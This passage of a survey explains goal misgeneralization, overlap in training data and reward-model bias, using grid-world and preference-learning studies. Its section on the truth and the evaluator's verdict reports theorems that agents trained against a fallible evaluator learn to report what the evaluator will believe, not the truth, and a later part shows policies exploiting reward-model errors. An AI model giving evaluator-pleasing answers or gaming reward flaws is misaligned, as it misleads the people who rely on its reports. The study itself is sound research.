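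A developer who adds variation must therefore consider every proxy that any part of the agent might learn. Levels with a coin at the end but no wall would penalize an agent that looks for walls. An agent that always moves right would still collect every coin, so these levels would not penalize it.

### The theorem on rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can pursue a proxy and still count as well trained, even if the training data include distinguishing levels. Because training seldom finds the best possible policy, they assume that it may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, where ε is called the optimization slack. Rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. As before, distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses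 more than C in each of these levels.

By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- is within ε of the best possible average reward in training
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment
- falls more than βC short of the best possible score on the intended goal in deployment.

The proof constructs this policy level by level, which is possible because the agent can see which level it is in:

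1. In each distinguishing level, let the policy pursue the proxy in a way that loses more than C. The definition of a distinguishing level guarantees that such a way exists. In every other level, let it pursue the proxy in any optimal way.
2. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the distinguishing ones, it can lose at most 1, which is the whole reward. Its average loss is therefore at most α, and α ≤ ε.
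3. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, which is more than βC on average.

For example, suppose α is 1%, ε is 2%, and the best policy earns 0.90 on average in training. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01, so it earns at least 0.89. Training may return any policy that earns 0.88 or more, so it may return this one. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy falls more than 0.45 short of the best possible score in deployment.

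Raising α above ε does not necessarily exclude such a policy, because it may lose less than the whole reward in each distinguishing level. If 3% of levels are distinguishing and the policy loses an average of 0.6 in them, its overall loss is 0.018, within the slack of 0.02. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC overall, so training cannot return it if αC ≥ ε. With C = 0.5 and ε = 2%, this requires α to be at least 4%. Even then, training could return a policy that fails in some distinguishing levels and succeeds in others.

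If α and ε are both zero, the theorem applies to a perfectly trained agent, as does the impossibility lemma of Friedl and colleagues. The agent they construct in their proof has a correct model of its environment and differs from the intended agent only in what it values. Learning more about the environment would therefore not correct its goal.

A policy that pursues the intended goal is also within the slack, so the theorem does not show which of the two policies training will find. Developers also can't easily determine ε. They can compare an agent's score with the best achievable score, but the difference may come from clumsy moves as well as from a wrong goal.

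### Thresholds in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured how often distinguishing levels had to occur in practice. They built three mazes modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues, each on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Each maze has one generator that produces mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing ones.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in training |
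|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

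The experiments varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column gives the results for ordinary training, in which the levels come from a fixed distribution. At smaller values of α, the agents scored worse on the intended goal. They still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The low scores therefore came mainly from pursuing the proxy rather than from a loss of skill.

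A small share can still mean a large number of levels. The training settings imply about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, so a 1% share is about 16,000 levels. A mouse could therefore encounter that many levels with the cheese placed at random and still learn to go to the corner. In about 7% of such levels, walls blocked every route to the cheese. No policy can earn reward there, so the effective share was slightly lower than the nominal one.

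The mouse's goal changed gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one mouse from each training setup in 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. As α increased, the mice found the cheese in more of these positions, but some had "blind spots" where they still failed. A good average score can therefore hide situations in which an agent does not pursue the intended goal.

Training only on distinguishing levels can create the opposite gap. In the keys-and-chests maze, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests.

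### Why no percentage is safe everywhere

These results do not support a rule such as "10% is enough". Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested no share between 10% and 100%. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failures, and Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share above zero. Even the three similar mazes differed by a factor of ten in the share they needed.

The threshold depends partly on the length of training. In the dish maze, agents with a share of 0.1% still pursued the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with further training. This fits the theorem, because longer training should reduce ε. At smaller shares, however, extra training helped less and less. Regret-based training seeks out levels where the agent falls short, and most versions of it achieved more in 200 million steps than ordinary training did in 1.5 billion.

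The amount of variation needed also depends on how the agent perceives its surroundings. In the dish maze, the agent receives a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, to encourage the agent to rely on the dish. When they used one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels made up a small share of training. Adding grids for the dish made misgeneralization much more likely. The mazes, rewards and α were the same in both cases, so an audit that counted distinguishing levels would have found no difference.

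The contents of the distinguishing levels also matter, as the maze with the growing cheese region suggests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly confined the cheese in their distinguishing levels to a square around the corner. Ordinary training did badly for every size of square, including the whole maze, so the share of distinguishing levels was probably too small for the cheese's position to make a difference.

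All these agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, so their thresholds may not apply to a larger model that has had other training. A developer could estimate the threshold for a particular system by planting a known goal and varying α, but the estimate would hold only for that combination of network, observations and training time.

### Misgeneralization despite informative rewards

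An agent can misgeneralize even when its training rewards contain enough information to tell the two goals apart. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns 1 point, and colliding with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

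Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. They trained ten agents per episode length, each for at least 3 billion steps, and discarded the best and the worst. There were almost always monsters in the first 25 steps of an episode, so agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had a reason to collect shields. In the longer test episodes, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields afterward and collected fewer apples as a result. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

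Even in short episodes, the agents earned points for the apples they ate and none for shields. An analyst with records of these episodes could conclude that apples are valuable in themselves and shields are not. To apply this to a world without monsters, the analyst would have to assume, correctly, that an apple's value does not depend on whether monsters are present. But an agent that always preferred shields did well in training, so the rewards did little to change that preference.

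An auditor should count the situations in which the two goals would lead to different actions, as well as the events that earn reward. A table of apples, shields and rewards would show plenty of variation, so an auditor who relied on it could miss the gap. The near-violation of overlap would appear in a count of how often the agent had to choose between apples and shields with no monsters left.

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent was at first not skilled enough to create the situations it needed to learn from. It got 1 point for each tree it chopped, in a grid with up to ten trees, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent learned continually, and the grid never reset. At first the agent was so slow that there were usually ten trees, and chopping faster always got it more points. When it became competent, it cut down every tree in most copies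 of the grid and got almost no points for a long time. It learned to leave some trees standing only after this experience of scarcity. In other runs, Shah and colleagues removed the small chance of a tree growing back on bare ground. The agent again cut down all the trees, and this time it could not recover.

### Whether overlap violations are necessary or sufficient

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a complete overlap violation. The mouse trained with randomly placed cheese in 1% of its levels still went to the corner, even though no relevant combination was missing from its training data. The monster world is another example, at least if we count the events that determine the reward.

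A weaker condition does seem necessary, which is that pursuing the proxy loses little reward on average during training. An agent whose proxy lost a lot of reward would score badly in training, and a developer would not consider it capable. But this condition follows partly from the definition of a proxy goal. It also does not specify how rare the distinguishing situations must be. In two of the three grid worlds, they could occur in almost one level in ten.

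An overlap violation is not sufficient for goal misgeneralization either. If two goals fit the training data equally well and the agent learns one of them, it has misgeneralized only if the developer intended the other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent without separating an object's colour from its shape, and it usually followed the colour. This is a failure only if the developer wanted it to follow the shape.

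Goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to keep its skills. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a readable set of if-then rules. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Its training data had the same kind of gap as CoinRun's, but getting stuck is closer to a failure of capability than to the pursuit of another goal.

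Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for telling these failures apart. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were trying to reach some square with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. On scripted paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that the agent was pursuing a goal when the path led efficiently to the wrong place, and about 7% when the path mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, and its result depends on which goals the researcher considers possible beforehand.

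### Later and larger tests

Brown and Young studied a much larger set of agents in 2026. For their main analysis, they trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or two kinds in successive stages, and tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, one for every pair of 24 objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. The study did not vary the share of distinguishing levels, so it provides no new threshold.

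This is another reason not to apply the earlier thresholds to other systems. The agents in the coin and cheese experiments started with no preferences from previous training. An agent may need more levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal if it already favours the proxy, and fewer if it already favours the intended goal. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, but the patterns they report hold across many sequences.

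*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a close parallel to keys and chests in a language model that moves through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still influenced the agent's path. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt did not fully suppress this association. The experiment did not vary how often the model had seen useless keys in training, so it cannot show how many such examples would have been enough to prevent this.

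## Overlap in preference data and human feedback

In the games described so far, a program computed the reward. Developers can't write a program that computes how helpful an answer is, so they often train a reward model on human or AI judgments and use it to score a language model's outputs during training. The judged texts correspond to the training levels in the games. If the qualities that judges care about rarely vary independently of other features of the text, the reward model may favour a proxy for those qualities before it is used to train the language model.

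### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A judge reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks the better one. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that

P(the judge prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If the rewards are equal, the judge picks either response with a probability of 50%. A lead of one point raises this to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. The developer then trains a network r_θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

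−Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It uses the same formula, but in place of r it puts β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model π_ref.

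The Bradley-Terry formula does not always fit people's preferences. Frauen and colleagues point out that some judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of rewards can represent.

### From whole texts to latent features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who treat the texts as treatments and the judge's choice as the outcome, want to know what the judge would have chosen between other texts. They need the same assumptions as the heart study. Exchangeability fails if, for example, medical experts write the technical prompts and also like technical answers more than other people do. Positivity, applied to whole texts, requires

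0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y′=y′) < 1 for every prompt and every pair of responses.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible responses of length 100. A language model that samples its words may give each of these responses some tiny probability, but any dataset will contain only a minuscule fraction of them.

As mentioned earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only among the features that determine the reward. These features are latent, meaning that nobody has labelled them. Let z^X stand for the features of the prompt, such as its topic, and z^T and z′^T for the features of the two responses, such as truthfulness. The weaker condition is

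0 < P(z^X, z^T, z′^T) < 1 for every combination of values.

If two features of a response matter and each has six levels, there are 36 kinds of response and 36² = 1,296 kinds of pair for each kind of prompt. A dataset of ordinary size could cover them.

This approach also requires latent sufficiency, the assumption that two texts with the same features always have the same reward. If the list of features leaves out something that judges care about, the model will attribute its effect to whatever usually accompanies it. The list should also include features of the prompt, such as the type of task, because conciseness matters more in a summary than in a story.

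Even the weaker condition often barely holds. Complete answers are rarely short, and answers about professional matters are rarely informal. The reward model also has to learn the features from the texts and choices alone.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following

To measure the damage from strong correlations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and responses with scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities. They took truthfulness (z₁) and instruction-following (z₂), and defined the true reward as

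r = ¼z₁ + ¾z₂.

The response with the higher reward won each comparison, and ties were broken at random. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed text representations from the language model Llama-3-8B. It received the texts and the winners but not the scores.

The four training sets each contained 15,000 comparisons but differed in the correlation between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. One test used new comparisons with the same correlation as the training set. The other used only comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

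| Correlation in training | Estimated share of training comparisons where the two scores disagree | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on familiar comparisons and by 6.7 on reversed ones. A developer who tested on a random held-out part of the data would therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so training on the full dataset is close to the condition in the third row.

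The reversed comparisons were harder even for the model trained without any correlation, probably because opposite differences in the two scores bring the rewards closer together. Comparing results down the last column therefore measures the effect of the correlation better than comparing them across the rows.

The second column comes from a formula in the paper's appendix, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which holds if the differences follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. A response that is better in both respects wins under any reward that gives both qualities positive weight, so the comparison provides no information about the weights. Only comparisons in which each response is better in one respect provide any, and with a correlation of 0.9, these make up about 2,150 of the 15,000. Every combination still occurs, so unlimited data would identify the weights, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar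 call the problem a near-violation.

Still, 14% is a larger share than was enough to correct the agents in the mazes. One reason for the difference may be that many disagreements do not distinguish the true reward from a particular alternative. For example, a reward with equal weights picks the same winner as the true reward whenever the responses differ more in instruction-following than in truthfulness. The reward model also had to infer a response's truthfulness from its text, whereas the mouse in the maze received the position of the cheese directly.

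### Labellers with different objectives

The second experiment concerns the labellers. HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, has two parts. In one, labellers chose the more helpful response to requests for assistance. In the other, they chose the more harmless response to prompts mostly meant to elicit harmful behaviour. The original data therefore do not show what a labeller who cares about helpfulness would prefer on prompts from the harmlessness part, or what one who cares about harmlessness would prefer on prompts from the helpfulness part.

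Other researchers had since added artificial labels for these missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used them to vary the share of comparisons in which the type of prompt matched the labeller's objective, from 50% (no link) to 100% (the original data). They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons at each level, and told the models the labeller's objective but not the type of prompt:

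- The base model receives the objective as one more input.
- The multihead model computes a single representation of the text and passes it to a separate output layer for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the representation. Training pushes the representation to defeat this network, and so to discard clues about the type of prompt.

The table gives their accuracy on mismatched comparisons.

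| Matching share in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With a perfect link, all three models fell below 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model, the best at every other level, came last. On matching comparisons it was right 68.4% of the time, so it would have scored best of the three on an ordinary test.

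The architecture mattered once the data contained some mismatched cases. When these made up 10% of the training set, or 3,000 comparisons, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points and the base model only 1.0. At 20%, the adversarial model was within 2.4 points of its accuracy with no link at all. The two causally inspired designs thus made better use of a small number of mismatched cases, but they could not make up for having none. They also required each labeller's objective, which real datasets seldom record.

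*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes another such design, which separates the features that should determine the reward from the rest. On mathematical problems, it made the reward model less sensitive to answer length. The ordinary models in that comparison had a marked bias against longer answers, although the better-known bias favours them.

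### The truth and the evaluator's verdict

In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to every comparison. Developers usually have only an evaluator's verdict. Whether a claim is true and whether the evaluator believes it are separate variables, but if the feedback is always correct, they always match in the training data.

In Friedl and colleagues' code example, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its label, "correct" or "faulty", matches the engineer's verdict.

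| Code | Engineer's verdict | Reward for answering "correct" | Reward for answering "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty | Correct | 1 | 0 |

If the engineer never errs, the last row is empty. When the engineer approves faulty code, the reward favours the proxy, so more feedback from the same engineer can fill that row only with examples that teach the wrong goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, levels with the coin in the middle would have counted against the proxy, because the reward function would have scored them correctly.

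Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. They call an agent honest if it reports what it believes is most probable, and an evaluation simulator if it reports what it expects the evaluator to believe. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally for the training reward under every distribution considered.

1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.
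2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain timing bug 80% of the time. An agent that recognizes the bug gets an average reward of 0.8 for calling the code correct and 0.2 for calling it faulty, so the optimal answer is dishonest. If the engineer overlooks the bug only 30% of the time, calling the code faulty gets 0.7, and the honest answer is optimal. But suppose that this 30% consists of all the files above a certain length. The agent can see the length, so it maximizes its reward by calling the long files correct and the short ones faulty. Errors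 that look random may therefore be learnable if the agent can predict when they occur.

The first theorem holds because the reward depends only on agreement with the evaluator, so the optimal agent gives the evaluator's likely verdict wherever it differs from the likely truth. The second follows from the impossibility lemma, because an infallible evaluator makes the training environment ambiguous between the two goals.

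The word "every" in the first theorem depends on exact optimality. If learnable mistakes affect one piece of code in a thousand, an honest agent loses at most 0.1% of the reward, so a training method that stops slightly short of the optimum could still produce an honest agent. Neither the lemma nor the second theorem gives the probability of the bad outcome. The second theorem still applies if a better evaluator replaces the engineer, as long as the new evaluator would err somewhere outside training. An evaluator here is any mechanism that decides the reward, including a team with software tools or another AI.

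The same problem affects evaluation. Frauen and colleagues consider a language model judge that systematically favours long responses. Without unbiased human labels, collecting more of its verdicts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### Coverage in preference optimization

Research on training language models from comparisons refers to overlap as "coverage", meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained model should give. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that if a good response lies outside the support of the comparisons, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged, however low the training loss becomes. In a real network, training on other responses can still shift that probability because all responses share the same parameters, but the comparisons do not control the direction of the shift.

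*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a 2024 theorem about how much coverage two families of methods need. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy. Global coverage means the starting model gives enough probability to every response that any candidate policy might favour. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage because it generates new responses during training.

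Global coverage is not enough either, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). The paper gives an example in which DPO can learn the wrong preferences even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. The preferences it learns depend on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Overlap ensures that the data contain enough information to identify the right preferences, but a method that fits a model of the wrong form may still not learn them.

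Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, express coverage as a number. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of the responses that policy π produces. The coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which

V(π_target) ≤ C × V(π_sampling)

in every direction. With a single feature, C is a ratio of variances. If conciseness has a variance of 1 among the target policy's responses and 0.01 among those shown to judges, C is 100. If conciseness never varies among the judged responses, no finite C exists. The coefficient therefore gives a scale that runs from good overlap through near-violations to a complete violation.

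Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error of any method restricted to n comparisons from the starting model shrinks no faster than √(C/n). A coefficient of 100 can thus require a hundred times as many comparisons. They then study a version of DPO that collects its data in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current model.
2. Ask the judge to compare them.
3. Update the model on these comparisons, and return to the first step.

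If the batches are large enough, each update brings the model closer to the target, and its responses then vary in more informative ways. To reach an error of ε, this procedure needs about C × ln(1/ε) comparisons, while a fixed dataset needs about C/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 4.6 × C comparisons for this procedure and 10,000 × C for a fixed dataset.

This result depends on Kim and colleagues' assumption that the features of the target policy's responses vary in every direction. In the maze experiment of Suau and colleagues, which seems to contradict the result, an agent's own routine removed variation from its data. If the ideal responses were always both truthful and confident, the assumption would fail, and sampling from a better model would not separate the two features. Kim and colleagues also describe a way of choosing response pairs in advance that doesn't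 need this assumption and takes only two rounds. All of these results assume that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so they concern how fast a model learns the judge's preferences and don't address whether the judge is right.

Online methods that use a reward model face a further difficulty. The policy generates new responses, but the reward model that scores them has usually learned from old comparisons. In the common version of this training, which penalizes departures from the starting model, the optimal policy is

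π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one response in 10,000 from the starting model combines a confident tone with an invented citation, and that the reward model mistakenly scores such responses 5 points above the others. With β = 0.5, training multiplies their odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and they become 69% of all responses. A combination too rare to affect the fit of the reward model can in this way dominate the behaviour of the policy trained on it.

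### Counterfactual response pairs

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier theoretical work in which DPO relied on irrelevant features even with unlimited data. This happens if those features predict the winner directly or correlate with features that do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's remark that unlimited data would resolve a near-violation is about what the data determine in principle, not what a particular method learns from them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) similarly found that standard reward models in robot tasks soon stopped improving as comparisons were added, because the extra data reinforced the same irrelevant features. A method that also used the judges' stated reasons kept improving.

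Another approach is to construct the missing comparisons. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. For a tie on which the model sees a reward difference m, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest when m = 0. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards indifference. A tie to which it is already indifferent has no effect, so Moya and colleagues select those with the largest absolute m.

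They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determine which is better, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. The researchers made ties by giving the better hotel another hotel's values for the seven irrelevant fields. In the other task, the safer of two responses is always preferred, and it usually contains more emojis in training but fewer in the test. They made ties by deleting the emojis from the safe response.

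With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly in 92.1% of the reversed hotel comparisons and 68.4% of the reversed emoji comparisons. With 500 random ties, the figures were 74.6% and 59.3%. These are large gains from a few hundred examples, but the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting anything else. They acknowledge that getting reliable ties for natural text is still an open problem.

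*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that aims to avoid listing the irrelevant features. Crome uses a language model to name the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites responses to make them better or worse on one of these qualities, which gives a comparison with a known winner. Crome also takes existing pairs of responses, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. Neither response answers the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore any other differences between them.

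Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback with and without these additions. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the additions raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's improvement over RRM came from the safety and reasoning questions. On reWordBench, which changes the wording or formatting of the texts but not their meaning, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was about 20% lower there than on RewardBench, compared with about 22% lower for RRM, so the model still depended heavily on surface features.

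Every version of Crome that included ties was more robust than the version with only the rewritten responses. A rewrite meant to change one quality often changes others too; a clearer answer may also be longer, for example. In the ties, the unrelated question makes these side effects irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized case with perfect rewrites, that the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. In practice, Crome uses a language model to select the qualities that matter and to check whether a rewrite has improved them. If the model treats confidence as accuracy, the new comparisons will contain the same gap as the old ones.

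*DynaCF* (2026) replaces most of this free rewriting with fixed rules that alter surface cues and leave the main content alone. The rules make each change easier to verify, but they can cover only cues that someone has thought of.

### Removing one feature at a time

Correcting a reward model for one irrelevant feature may lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from its reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments) in a response. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

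Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction of a reward bias from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The difference may appear only in the responses that the policy produces after training on the corrected reward, which the test set may not represent. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to rule out a shift to another feature.

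## Which objective training produces when the data cannot decide

A learning method returns an answer even for combinations that never occurred in its data. In the altered heart study, that answer depended on which method the analyst chose. Similarly, when two goals fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one the agent acquires.

### Two curves through the same points

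Suppose doctors give a drug in doses of 0, 1 or 2 units, and patients' average level of some hormone is then 1, 2 or 4, respectively. One analyst fits the curve 2ˣ, where x is the dose, and another fits 1 + x/2 + x²/2.

| Dose | Average in the data | 2ˣ | 1 + x/2 + x²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | no patients | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | no patients | 64 | 22 |

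Both curves match the data exactly, so data from another million patients on the same three doses would not help choose between them. The curves are close at a dose of 3 but differ almost threefold at 6. The first analyst may have a good reason for the choice, such as knowing that the hormone stimulates its own production, but that knowledge comes from biology rather than from the table.

A neural network's architecture, training algorithm, random starting weights and any earlier training determine how it behaves on inputs the data does not cover. The impossibility lemma leaves out these influences by assuming indifference between equally good agents. Researchers have proposed several reasons why real training methods favour some goals over others.

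### Simplicity, frequent rewards and early learning

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features, or because it is "denser", meaning that the agent succeeds at it more often, as may have happened with keys in the game with chests. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward after training on a proxy for it. Learning a dense proxy can therefore help an agent succeed in training, and it does harm only where the proxy and the goal diverge.

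A preference for simple goals can also help the developer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English". If all the training examples are in English, this preference favours the broader goal, which most developers would want. But if no example contained a harmful request, the same preference would also favour "follow instructions" over "follow instructions unless they would hurt someone".

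The order of training matters too. Brown and Young, who trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, model an agent's value for an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal object raises these values until the object reaches a target value, and the features that the network learns fastest gain the most. If w holds the agent's learned state, φ marks which features the goal object has, and S is a matrix that describes how readily the network learns each feature, then training changes w to

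w + [(target − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

For example, let the target be 1, and let S give shapes a weight of 2 and colours a weight of 1. These weights count twice, once in learning and once in valuing, so a shape gains four times as much as a colour. After training on black crosses, the agent values "cross" at 0.80 and "black" at 0.20. If it then trains on red crosses, which already score 0.80, only 0.20 remains to be learned, of which "cross" gains 0.16 and "red" gains 0.04. The agent still values "black" at 0.20, so it would favour a black ring over a red one, although its latest goal was red.

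This matches the real agents, whose early preferences also persisted and in which a feature shared by the two goals inhibited the learning of new ones. The full model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation.

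### The yellow-gem test

In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the only source of reward in training was a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape never varied separately. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

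Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 81% and 94%, so the agent clearly favoured the gem. This does not show that neural networks generally learn colour before shape. It also does not show what the agent was detecting, since "colour" and "shape" are people's descriptions of the images.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. They built a simpler maze without these differences and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

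Of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the training levels), most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. The difference depends on which colour values an agent uses to find the line. A computer stores an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid. In the green grid, a green line looks like the line from training, so an agent that relies on this grid appears to choose by shape. An agent that relies on the red grid can barely detect the green line and goes to the gem.

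Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of grid is arbitrary and can change with the seed. This choice does not fully explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, less than they had expected. There were also rare exceptions. Of the 512 agents they trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

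Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their mazes, where shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour. An auditor therefore cannot assume which feature will have more influence. The list of rival goals should include features as the network receives them, such as "bright in the green grid". Testing one trained agent does not show which goal another training run would produce.

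### Language models as mixtures of policies

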